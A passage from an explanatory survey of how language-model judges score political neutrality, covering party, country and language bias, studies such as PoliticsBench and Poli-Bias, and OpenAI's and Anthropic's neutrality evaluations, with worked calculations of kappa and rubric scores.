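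The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary for the public, treats the models' high agreement when no author was named as a sign of neutrality. But the models had written the statements in reply to a request for "the right position to hold", so few of the statements probably took positions that they all opposed. Four judges with the same political lean would also have agreed with each other's statements. Even when no author was named, DeepSeek gave Grok 2's statements on Taiwan an average score of only 0.56, compared with 0.92 for its own.

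An evaluator can prevent the author effect by withholding the author's identity from the judge. LaQual's judge isn't told who developed an app, so the developer's nationality can't affect the score unless the app's answer reveals it. This is harder when names are part of the text, as in a policy proposal that mentions its supporters.

Chupilkin (2026) tested that case in *Geopolitical alignment*. Four models rated their approval of two technical policies, a shared digital customs platform and a shared platform for reporting cyber incidents, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt named the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter and otherwise stayed the same. In half of the experiment the models gave only a number, and in the other half they added a short justification. The table gives the average approval.

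| Model | Reply | US | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Number only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | With justification | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | Number only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet | With justification | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Number only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | With justification | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
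| DeepSeek Chat | Number only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat | With justification | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

DeepSeek's scores barely differed between supporters until it had to justify them, and then it gave much lower scores when the supporter was China or Russia. Gemini's penalties were smaller when it gave reasons. A test that asks only for scores may therefore miss or overstate the bias of a judge that gives reasons in use. LaQual's prompt asks for reasons, so a test of its judge should ask for them too.

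Chupilkin accepts that a supporter's identity can matter, since other countries may not trust a security platform that Russia backs. But he objects that the models include this in the score without being instructed to and without disclosing how much it counts. The test covers only two policies, with ten runs for each combination of policy and supporter, so the figures are rough.

Country names don't always have this much effect. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of replies about international conflicts and scored five kinds of bias from 0 to 3. Hiding the countries' identities changed its scores only slightly. The prompt required the judge to support each score with quotes from both replies, which may have made it rely more on the text.

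### Scoring left-wing and right-wing statements

Leaving out names doesn't help if the judge responds to the political position itself. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for this kind of bias in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. A reward model gives a text a single number, which developers use in training to steer a chatbot towards replies that people prefer. Like an LLM judge, it scores open-ended text, but it learns what to reward from examples instead of reading a rubric.

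In one study, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. Three public reward models trained on human preferences gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The largest model favored them most, but the three models also differed in their training data.

To test whether the left-leaning scores came from the politics of the people who supplied the preferences, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to prefer true statements over false ones. They used four collections of facts, covering science, Wikipedia entries, everyday knowledge, and questions that tend to elicit false answers. They removed the examples that touched on politics, which made up about 2% of one collection and under 1% of the others. They trained language models of three sizes on each collection,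 and 11 of the 12 combinations still gave left-leaning statements higher scores.

The lean might also come from wording. If false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more words like "not", a reward model might learn to mark down statements containing them. A simple program that used only short word sequences reproduced the lean for the everyday facts but not for the other three collections.

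The lean also varied by topic. Both kinds of reward model favoured the left on climate, energy and labour unions, and the right on taxation. The climate gap may partly reflect accuracy, because the left-leaning statement often has better evidence. That explanation is less convincing for labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. The researchers audited the statements for relevance and quality, but one statement in a pair may still have had better support than the other. The reward models were also small by current standards.

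These tests measure stance, agreement, approval or reward, and none uses a quality rubric like LaQual's. They show that political cues can change a model's numbers, sometimes by a lot, but the effect on a rubric score could be smaller or larger.

### When judges disagree about neutrality

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four language models judge the same articles from both encyclopedias about 1,394 politicians who had served in government. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that xAI's model Grok writes, and xAI presents it as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated each article on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against the politician, through neutral, to strongly biased in favour. The prompt defined neutrality in eight points based on Wikipedia's policy.

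DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles as neutral, Mistral about 83%, Grok about 68% and Claude 25%. At most one of these shares can be correct. The definition of neutral doesn't specify how much praise an article can contain, so two judges could give different labels even if they rate the slant the same. For example, both might place an article at 0.4 on a scale from 0 (perfectly neutral) to 1 (clearly favourable). If one judge labels anything below 0.5 as neutral and the other anything below 0.3, only the first will label the article neutral.

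It is unclear whether Claude or the three more lenient judges rated the articles correctly, since neither being in the majority nor being strict makes a judge accurate. Vlahos and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may rate fewer articles as biased because it generally restricts what it will discuss. Claude rated 55% of the articles as biased in favour of the politician, and it may have detected real flattery or mistaken ordinary accounts of a career for praise. Human raters from different political sides could help settle this, but the study had none.

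The comparison between the encyclopedias is more informative than the shares, because a judge's strictness affects its ratings of both. All four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, though Grok found the smallest difference. Vlahos and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the articles, not the judges. Grok's ratings are evidence against simple favouritism towards its own writing, but all four judges may prefer Wikipedia's style because they saw so much of it in training. When the researchers reran 100 article pairs without the definition of neutrality, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. This makes the prompt an unlikely cause but doesn't rule out a shared preference.

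The same uncertainty affects the political pattern. The judges rated Grokipedia as more favorable than Wikipedia to politicians on the economic right and less favorable to supporters of LGBT equality. The researchers subtracted each judge's rating of one encyclopedia's article from its rating of the other's, so if a judge rates every article about a right-wing politician as slightly too flattering, the error cancels out. But a judge that detects praise of the right more readily than praise of the left could still skew the difference, because the two encyclopedias may contain different amounts of praise.

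### A balanced response that scores 15.5

Judges can agree closely with each other and still misplace the political centre. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) measures political lean on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Eight models play through 20 scenarios, such as a dispute over a halfway house in the neighbourhood. Three judges (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) then score the replies from 0 to 20 on each of ten traits. Five traits, including egalitarianism, count as left, and the other five, including attachment to tradition, count as right.

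Khetan and Khetan checked the judges with three control responses. The left-leaning one received an average score of 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. The judges separated left from right, but they didn't put the balanced response at 0. Their scores for it had a standard deviation of only 1.6, so without the control, their agreement would have looked like evidence of accuracy.

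Seven of the eight models averaged between 24.8 and 38.6, which the paper reports as a statistically significant left lean. The significance test compares each average with 0. If balanced text really scores 15.5, the comparison should be with 15.5, and the seven leans shrink to between 9.3 and 23.1. Grok, whose −7.8 was not significantly different from 0, moves to −23.3. In the paper's second set of overall scores for the same models, Gemini gets 14.2, so the same correction would move it from left-leaning to almost exactly balanced. Subtracting 15.5 from every score doesn't change the order of the models or the gaps between them, so a shifted zero affects claims like "this model leans left" but not "this model is further left than that one".

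This correction is only an illustration, because the 15.5 comes from one response. Using the midpoint between the left and right controls, −6.1, as the centre would make every model look more left-leaning. Khetan and Khetan interpret the right-leaning control's large negative score as a sign that judges penalise right-leaning responses, but that control may have been more extreme than the left-leaning one.

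The shift may also come from the rubric and have little to do with the judges' politics. PoliticsBench counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing trait, with a weight of 0.875, and "moral certainty" as a right-wing trait, with a weight of −1. To get the overall score, it subtracts 10 from each trait score, multiplies by the weight and adds up the results. Suppose a balanced response gets 18 for nuance, 4 for moral certainty and 10 for everything else:

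0.875 × (18 − 10) + (−1) × (4 − 10) = 7 + 6 = 13

The response scores 13 without taking a side. A chatbot that gives careful, qualified answers would look left-wing for the same reason. Developers' neutrality tests also use a model as the grader, so they need balanced controls too.

### Does training for harmlessness and honesty cause a left lean?

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest inevitably makes it lean left. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion. The values behind this are preventing harm and treating people fairly, which liberals tend to stress most. Conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines don't ask models to promote. Honesty has a similar effect when one side rejects the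 scientific evidence more often, as with climate change and vaccines. A model that gave false claims equal weight would seem more neutral but be less truthful. Hagendorff concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against the training itself.

This is partly persuasive. If one side denies human-caused climate change more often, its lower average accuracy score reflects quality rather than bias.

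It is harder to show that the lean is inevitable. The left and the right both appeal to harm and fairness. Opponents of abortion see it as a serious harm, and opponents of high taxes often call them unfair. During training, developers and their raters choose which harms count. Hagendorff acknowledges that the current focus on harm and fairness is narrow and that a right-wing version of the training could stress other values.

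The evidence on honesty is also mixed. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues for the claim that training models on truthful data makes them lean further left, probably because the scientific consensus fits liberal positions. That consensus could explain the results on climate, but not the preference for left-wing statements about labour unions. The reward models trained only on facts also favoured the right on taxation and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues leave open what causes the left lean.

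Studies also disagree about when the lean appears. A base model has learned from a huge collection of text but hasn't yet been trained to be a helpful and harmless chatbot. Hagendorff thinks the lean comes mainly from that later training, and Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models were further right than chatbots. But *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models' policy recommendations already leaned left, though generally less than those of chatbots. Some of the lean may therefore come from the original text, with later training adding to it.

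Right-leaning models also exist. The same study included one that developers had trained to lean right, and its recommendations mostly leaned that way. Grok's average on PoliticsBench was also on the right. Hagendorff could reply that such models are less harmless or less honest. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence. If a model counts as badly trained simply because it leans right, no result could contradict the theory.

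Hagendorff's argument is about what chatbots write. Even if it is right, it doesn't justify giving an essay a lower score for structure or clarity because of its conclusion. The effects of party and country names may also have other causes. Vallejo Vera and Driggers attribute the party effect to the contexts in which party names appear in the training text. Germani and Spitale suggest that models learn what to expect from people of each nationality, and that later training may reinforce this. Neither explanation requires a left-leaning judge, and Grok 2 even gave a left-wing healthcare proposal a 0 because the prompt attributed it to an American.

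## Using a model to grade another model's political neutrality

Developers use language models to test whether their chatbots are politically neutral. But the judging model's scores can change in response to party names, countries and political positions, so it may have the same slant it is meant to detect.

### The circularity argument

The objection has five steps:

1. A neutrality score depends on what the judge treats as balanced.
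2. The judge learned this from text and human feedback similar to those that shaped the chatbot under test. Sometimes the two are the same model.
3. The judge and the chatbot may therefore share a slant.
4. If they do, the judge can mistake slanted replies for balanced ones.
5. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot is neutral or only agrees with the judge.

Suppose 0 is the true centre of a political scale and positive numbers are to its left. If the chatbot's replies are at 10 and the judge also places the centre at 10, the measured slant is 10 − 10 = 0. A truly neutral chatbot would score 0 − 10 = −10 and look right-wing.

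The argument shows only that a good score is ambiguous, not that it is wrong. A shared slant can even make a chatbot look worse. Suppose a chatbot writes a better essay for gun control than against it, and the judge overrates arguments for gun control. The judge's bias then exaggerates the real gap between the essays. Shared ignorance has the opposite effect. If neither model has learned the best case against gun control, the judge may rate a weak version as equally good. The direction of a judge's error is also hard to predict. The judges that Khetan and Khetan used rated a balanced text as left-leaning, whereas judges whose centre was too far left would have rated it as right-leaning.

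Checking whether a model judges neutrality fairly requires evidence that doesn't depend on a similar model's assessment of balance. People from both sides can rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Testers can count things that need little interpretation, such as how often a chatbot refuses each side. They can also hide names that might influence the judge, or give it texts that both sides already accept as balanced. A second judge helps only if it makes different errors. Khetan and Khetan chose judges from the left, right and centre, but acknowledge that they classified them using their own experimental results, not an independent standard.

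### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics from US party platforms and cultural debates. Each topic has a neutral question, plus a mildly slanted one and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, for example, the charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal one asks about "racist border militarization".

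The grader is GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. It looks for five kinds of bias:

- **User invalidation:** the reply dismisses the user's view on political grounds, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** the reply repeats and amplifies the slant of the question.
- **Personal political expression:** the chatbot presents a political opinion as its own.
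- **Asymmetric coverage:** the reply emphasises one legitimate view and neglects others, although the user didn't ask for one side.
- **Political refusal:** the chatbot declines a political question without a valid reason.

The overall score runs from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The worst scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. It also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That share is low partly because users rarely ask politically slanted questions.

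GPT-5 thinking was also one of the tested models, so it graded its own replies. The risk of a shared slant is probably greatest for asymmetric coverage, because scoring it requires judging which views are legitimate and what a fair summary of each would include. Spotting a refusal requires much less political judgement.

OpenAI also wrote reference answers that follow its Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. It used them to develop the rubric and check the grader's scores. If the grader's scores are consistent with the reference answers, the grader is applying OpenAI's standard correctly, but the standard could still be slanted.

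Even the reference answers don't score 0, which OpenAI attributes to a strict rubric. The answers may contain some bias, or the grader may penalise unbiased text, but 0 is a poor baseline in either case. If the reference answers scored 0.04, for example, a fall from 0.10 to 0.07 would cut the raw score by 30% but halve its distance from the reference score.

The models were most biased after emotionally charged questions, and charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones. The models may shift left more easily than right, the liberal questions may be more provocative, or the grader may detect one kind of slant more readily. Having people from both parties rate the questions and replies could help separate these explanations.

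### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares two replies with each other, so the judge doesn't have to locate a political centre. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay or a funny story for each position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades the replies on three measures:

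- **Even-handedness:** whether both replies are similarly helpful, with comparable depth, engagement and evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a reply acknowledges counterarguments or uncertainty.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines the request.

To judge even-handedness, the grader chooses between "the first reply is better", "the second is better" and "both are similarly helpful". Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* counts a pair as even-handed if the grader gives the third option a probability above 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

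The other two measures, refusals and acknowledgement of opposing views, help to interpret these figures. A model that refused both sides could pass as even-handed, but Grok almost never refused, and even Llama 4 refused only 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. These rates are harder to interpret, because a user who asks for a one-sided essay may not want counterarguments.

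The models also ran under different conditions. Claude, Grok and Llama 4 had their system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Claude's system prompt tells it to be even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect results, so some of GPT-5's lower score may come from the set-up.

Comparing replies removes the need to define a neutral point, but the judge's preferences can still affect the scores. The rubric includes persuasiveness, and the judge may rate one side's arguments as more persuasive. The test also measures only how well a model helps each side, so it would not detect a model that writes equally good essays for both but recommends the left-wing policy whenever a user asks it to choose.

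Anthropic still used this test in 2026, with a Claude model as the grader. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report released with the model, three Anthropic models score within about one percentage point of each other for even-handedness. Anthropic had also changed how the test handles unusual output formats, which slightly altered earlier models' results. When scores are this close, small technical changes can matter as much as differences between models. The models differed more on the opposing-perspectives measure, where Sonnet 5 acknowledged other views nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6.

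### Accuracy or shared error?

Anthropic checked its grader by having other models grade replies to 250 of the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades for even-handedness agreed with Claude Opus 4.1's on 94% of the pairs and with GPT-5's on 92%. In a similar evaluation, human raters agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that models are "substantially more consistent than human raters".

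Most of the pairs were even-handed, however, so two graders would often agree by chance. If each grader labelled a random 90% of the pairs as even-handed, they would agree on 82% of them:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Cohen's kappa would then be

(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

This is close to the kappa of 0.55 that Anthropic reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Anthropic acknowledges the imbalance and recommends comparing the models' agreement rate with the human raters' rate instead. That comparison is fair only if the human raters had a similar mix of pairs. If 90% of their pairs were even-handed, the human raters' 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.17. With an equal split, it would correspond to 0.70, which is higher than the models' 0.55. Anthropic doesn't report the mix.

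Even high agreement beyond chance would not show that the graders are accurate. Suppose each pair has a correct label, either even-handed or not. When two graders disagree on 8% of the pairs, one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy is at most 96%. It could be far lower, because they could both be wrong on many of the other 92%. If their errors were independent, 92% agreement would imply that each was about 96% accurate. But Claude and GPT-5 probably learned from much of the same text, and they used the same rubric, so their errors may not be independent.

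The lower agreement among people may also be informative. Some of their disagreement comes from carelessness, but raters with different politics can reasonably disagree about whether two essays are equally good. If Democrats and Republicans disagree about a pair of essays, that is evidence about the pair's neutrality, and two models that both give the Democratic answer would miss it. Anthropic doesn't break down its human ratings by party.

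The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair when one reply only noted that the issue was complex and never made the requested argument, or when one side got noticeably better arguments. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. The rubric covers evidence and persuasiveness, so Claude's stricter interpretation seems closer to it. But this means Llama 4's score of 66% partly reflects how strictly Claude applies the rubric, and a reader can't separate this from Llama 4's slant.

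### Checks beyond a second opinion

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, found a similar split when they applied Anthropic's rubric to 11 models in 16 languages. They had three possible judges grade the same 2,419 pairs of replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2% of the pairs as even-handed, and Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% as even-handed. The researchers then read 12 of the pairs that Gemini rated as unbalanced and GPT-5.4-mini didn't, and they agreed with Gemini on 11. In one kind of case, a reply listed the arguments the user had requested and then rebutted each one. GPT-5.4-mini counted this as help because the reply had substance.

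A third judge, Cohere's Command A, gave lower refusal scores when the other judges gave higher ones, apparently because it applied the scale backwards. Adding it to a panel would have made the panel's average worse.

The judges agreed much more on the pattern of unevenness than on its level. All three found that the uneven pairs were concentrated in the same topics and mostly favoured the side supporting the policy. Amayuelas and colleagues also searched the replies for refusal phrases and checked the matches by hand. The models refused to argue against a policy 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for one. This count supports the judges' finding without relying on a model to judge balance, although most of the refusals came from three of the 11 models. Nobody has compared the even-handedness grades with independent human ratings.

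*Poli-Bias* describes acts that may break international law, such as an attack by one country on another, and then swaps the two countries. Seven models analysed both versions, giving a total of 5,600 pairs for each set of prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the differences between the two analyses in each pair from 0 to 15. None of the seven models came from Anthropic, so the judge never graded a model from its own family.

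Half of the country pairs were in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other half were controls, either invented countries or real ones without a prominent recent conflict, such as France and Germany. Any two long replies differ somewhat, so the controls serve as a baseline. Replies differed more for the pairs in conflict or tension than for the controls, by between 0.50 points (Google's Gemma 4) and 2.11 points (Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B).

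A judge biased for or against Russia or Israel could distort this gap, but hiding the country names lowered scores for countries in dispute by only 0.20 points more than scores for invented countries. That difference is small compared with Qwen's gap but not with Gemma's. The second judge, GLM-4.7, scored the disputed pairs 1.52 to 2.17 points higher than Claude did but ranked the models in almost the same order (correlation 0.93), so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

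Two people also rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The table shows agreement as a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Comparison | All 50 pairs | Randomly chosen half |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude and the people | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.7 and the people | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the other half for its strong disagreements, so the right-hand column better represents ordinary cases. Claude comes fairly close to human agreement in that column, but neither judge is a good substitute for a person on difficult pairs.

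Panels of judges also agree less on difficult cases than on typical ones. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, three judges ranked replies from left to right almost identically (correlations of at least 0.91) when the chatbot knew nothing about the user. When the user had stated both an identity and an opinion, the judges agreed less about how far the chatbot had shifted (correlations of 0.38 to 0.76). The 0.626 correlation with human ratings comes from this harder condition. The researchers list circularity as a limitation and therefore rely on shifts between conditions, which assumes that the judges' bias is constant.

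Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, found better agreement between model judges and people. They tested whether politically loaded words, such as "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants", change a chatbot's position. Three model judges scored the written replies, and their median score correlated at 0.85 with the consensus of human raters on 200 replies. The judges and raters still disagreed on about a fifth of the replies, either about which side a reply took or about whether it was neutral.

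The human raters were members of the research team, and they rated only replies from open-weight models. Correlations between the judges were 0.70 to 0.79 for these replies but 0.44 to 0.62 for replies from closed models, so the human validation covers the easier material. Every judge found that loaded wording moved the models in the expected direction, but the share of cases in which it reversed an open-weight model's position ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge.

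### Should developers grade their own models?

A developer that tests its own chatbot chooses the definition of neutrality, the prompts and the judge, and benefits from a good result. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* reports that an executive order by President Trump requires chatbots from companies that do business with the US government to be free from political bias. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's reported improvement came from the company's own evaluation and definitions. An independent tester could still choose a biased judge, but would have less reason to choose one that favors the chatbot.

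Anthropic has partly addressed the concern that its grader favours Claude. It published its prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat the test with a different judge, and Amayuelas and colleagues reused the rubric. Anthropic's own grader also scored Gemini and Grok slightly higher than Claude. That is evidence against crude favouritism, though Anthropic's definition of even-handedness may still happen to suit Claude.

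Researchers can also measure whether a judge favours its own replies. Amayuelas and colleagues found that Command A rated its own pairs as even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did. Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini differed from the other judges by less than half a percentage point when they graded themselves. Self-grading therefore doesn't always inflate scores, but this comparison would miss a bias that all three judges share.

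Users from both parties could provide a standard that doesn't come from a model. They would rate the slant of the same replies without knowing which developer's model wrote them, and researchers would report each party's ratings separately. Suppose the scale runs from −3 (favours the right) to 3 (favours the left). Democrats rate one reply 0.2 on average, and Republicans rate it 0.4. For another reply, the averages are −1.0 and 1.6. With equal numbers from each party, both replies average 0.3, but each party thinks the second reply favours the other side.

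The main objection to using user ratings to measure neutrality is that perceived slant isn't the same as inaccuracy, so a chatbot that aims for equal ratings from Democrats and Republicans might become vague or misleading about facts that one party rejects. Researchers can address this by measuring accuracy and helpfulness separately. Ratings from the two parties also leave out independents and people in other countries, and collecting them for every new model is expensive. Researchers could still use a sample of user ratings to check whether a cheaper model judge places the political centre where either party would.

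Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that moderate opinions are political positions too, so the spectrum has no neutral point. User ratings don't solve this problem, but they replace the search for a true centre with a narrower question, whether both sides consider a reply fair. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, calls for a clear and practical definition, and fairness as judged by both sides is at least a candidate.

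### How the criterion changes the verdict

A dispute in 2026 shows how much test results depend on the definition of neutrality. The Washington Post reported that ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its replies to political questions. The newspaper had limited each reply to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. In September a critic repeated the test, got similar results and then removed the restrictions step by step. The table shows the share of replies with only left-leaning arguments.

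| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the newspaper's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions removed as well | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats supported the answer labelled left-leaning and at least 30% of Republicans supported the one labelled right-leaning.

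These steps changed the task, but the critic also changed the criterion. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 rescored the replies for any preference between the two sides. By that standard, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's replies and 29.5% of Claude's leaned left at least slightly. When the judges assessed the overall position instead, they rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's replies as left of centre, but only 10.5% as solidly left-wing. GPT-5.5 therefore looks mostly balanced if neutrality means presenting both sides, and mostly left-leaning if it means having no preference.

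Disagreement over individual labels explains little of the dispute. When GPT-5.6 Sol applied the newspaper's criterion to the newspaper's own data, it gave the same label in 178 of 180 cases. A more accurate judge would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which questions to ask, how long the answers could be and what to count as neutral. The circularity objection also applies to the rescoring, since both judges came from the companies whose models they scored. The critic checked 30 of the scores without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with all of them, but one reader can't show how the replies look to people on both political sides.

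## Cultural and language bias in the judge

A judge of political text can understand an essay and still score it unfairly. When a text comes from another language or culture, the judge may also misunderstand it or its context. Three failures can distort the score, and each needs its own test.

The judge may be poor at reading the language of the output. For example, it might give the Swahili version of a travel plan a lower score than the English version because it misreads a sentence about bus times. Researchers can find this failure by scoring the same content in both languages and checking whether the score changes.

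The judge may read the text correctly but lack the cultural knowledge to notice an error. *JuICE* (2026), a collection of mistakes in AI-written answers, includes a story set in Indonesia that treats the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, though many Indonesian readers associate it with death and spirits. A test for this failure needs people from the culture to mark the errors. Translating the story wouldn't expose the failure, because a judge that misses the mistake in one language will probably miss it in another.

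The judge may also prefer one culture's norms where several are acceptable. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, give the example of convenience-store food, which Americans associate with low quality and people in mainland China associate with fresh, reliable meals. A judge that marks down a travel plan for including lunch at a convenience store may be applying the American norm. The plan contains no error for an expert to mark, so researchers have to compare the judge's scores with those of people from each culture.

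*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, notes that a judge's command of a language and its knowledge of a culture can be independent. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tests language, cultural knowledge, values and safety separately for ten cultures. One reward model scored 78.1 for German, 75.9 for English and 67.6 for Arabic.

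### The same answer in many languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models judge translations of the same answers in 25 languages, across five tasks such as summaries and maths problems. They measured agreement between languages with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, treating each language as a rater. They report an average of about 0.3, but the individual results in the paper average 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

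A judge can have a kappa this low and still usually give the same verdict in different languages. Every answer in the test was correct, and GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to questions about a text, so its verdicts in two languages would agree 95.4% of the time by chance. Its kappa of 0.14 corresponds to actual agreement of about 96.1%. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but it accepted only 65.6% of them, and its verdicts in two languages agreed about 79% of the time. Kappa therefore mainly shows whether a judge rejects the same answers in every language, and GPT-3.5 mostly rejected different ones.

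Agreement with the English verdicts was highest for European languages. On the questions about a text, kappa for German and Spanish ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On maths problems in Telugu, Llama 3.3's kappa was 0.002. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for many languages. A majority vote of three open models beat the least consistent of the three in eight of ten comparisons, but beat the most consistent in only two.

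Since Fu and Liu used only correct answers, their test can't show whether judges detect bad ones. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) damaged good answers in five ways, for example by cutting sentences, changing numbers or repeating text. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then chose between the original and the damaged version, shown in both orders.

| Language | Chose the original | Same verdict in both orders | Combined reliability score |
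|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63.0% | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67.0% | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64.0% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48.0% | 0.550 |

The combined score starts from accuracy and consistency and applies penalties for favouring a position or longer answers. The gap between Hindi and Swahili is 16 points on this score, or 23% of the Hindi score, and 17.5 points on accuracy. KC wrongly describes the combined gap as 23 points and says that accuracy alone understates it. The figures are rough because KC used only ten original answers per language and one judge. One kind of damage to the answers removes capitalised words, but the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters, so the task may not have been equally hard in every language.

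Other results don't fit a simple ranking from large languages to small ones. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that judges' preference for a position was weak in French, Hindi and Yoruba (0.07 to 0.09) but stronger in English, Spanish and Norwegian (at least 0.20). In *PowerBench* (2026), two judges decided whether chatbots had refused a request, and they agreed about as well in seven other languages (kappas of 0.77 to 0.80) as in English (0.78). However, refusals are easier to recognise than quality, and people checked only the English replies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that, in a test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, judges differed from human experts most in Japanese and Telugu. There is far more Japanese text online than Telugu, so a shortage of training text can't be the only cause.

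### Do judges prefer answers in English?

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on 11,478 questions, each shown with one right and one wrong answer. The questions came from a multiple-choice exam that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. They did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, although Italian has less web text, so similarity to English may also matter.

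The gap between English and other languages was smallest in maths and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. Missing cultural knowledge could explain this, but so could translation, which probably changes a psychology question more than an equation.

The researchers then paired an English answer with one in another language. They measured the preference for English as the judge's accuracy when the English answer was right minus its accuracy when the other answer was right. Suppose these accuracies are 85% and 65%. The judge then chooses English 85% of the time when English is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong. Overall, it chooses English 60% of the time, although English is right only half the time.

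Most judges favoured English answers when the question was also in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still favoured English answers for nearly every language, while M-Prometheus, a model trained to judge in many languages, usually favoured answers in the language of the question. All the judges had instructions to ignore the language of the answers.

A possible cause is that judges prefer text they find predictable. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and Zhou and colleagues found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between the difference in perplexity and the judge's preference. Squaring these shows that perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. They then added the language itself to the prediction:

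preference = constant + b × difference in perplexity + language effect

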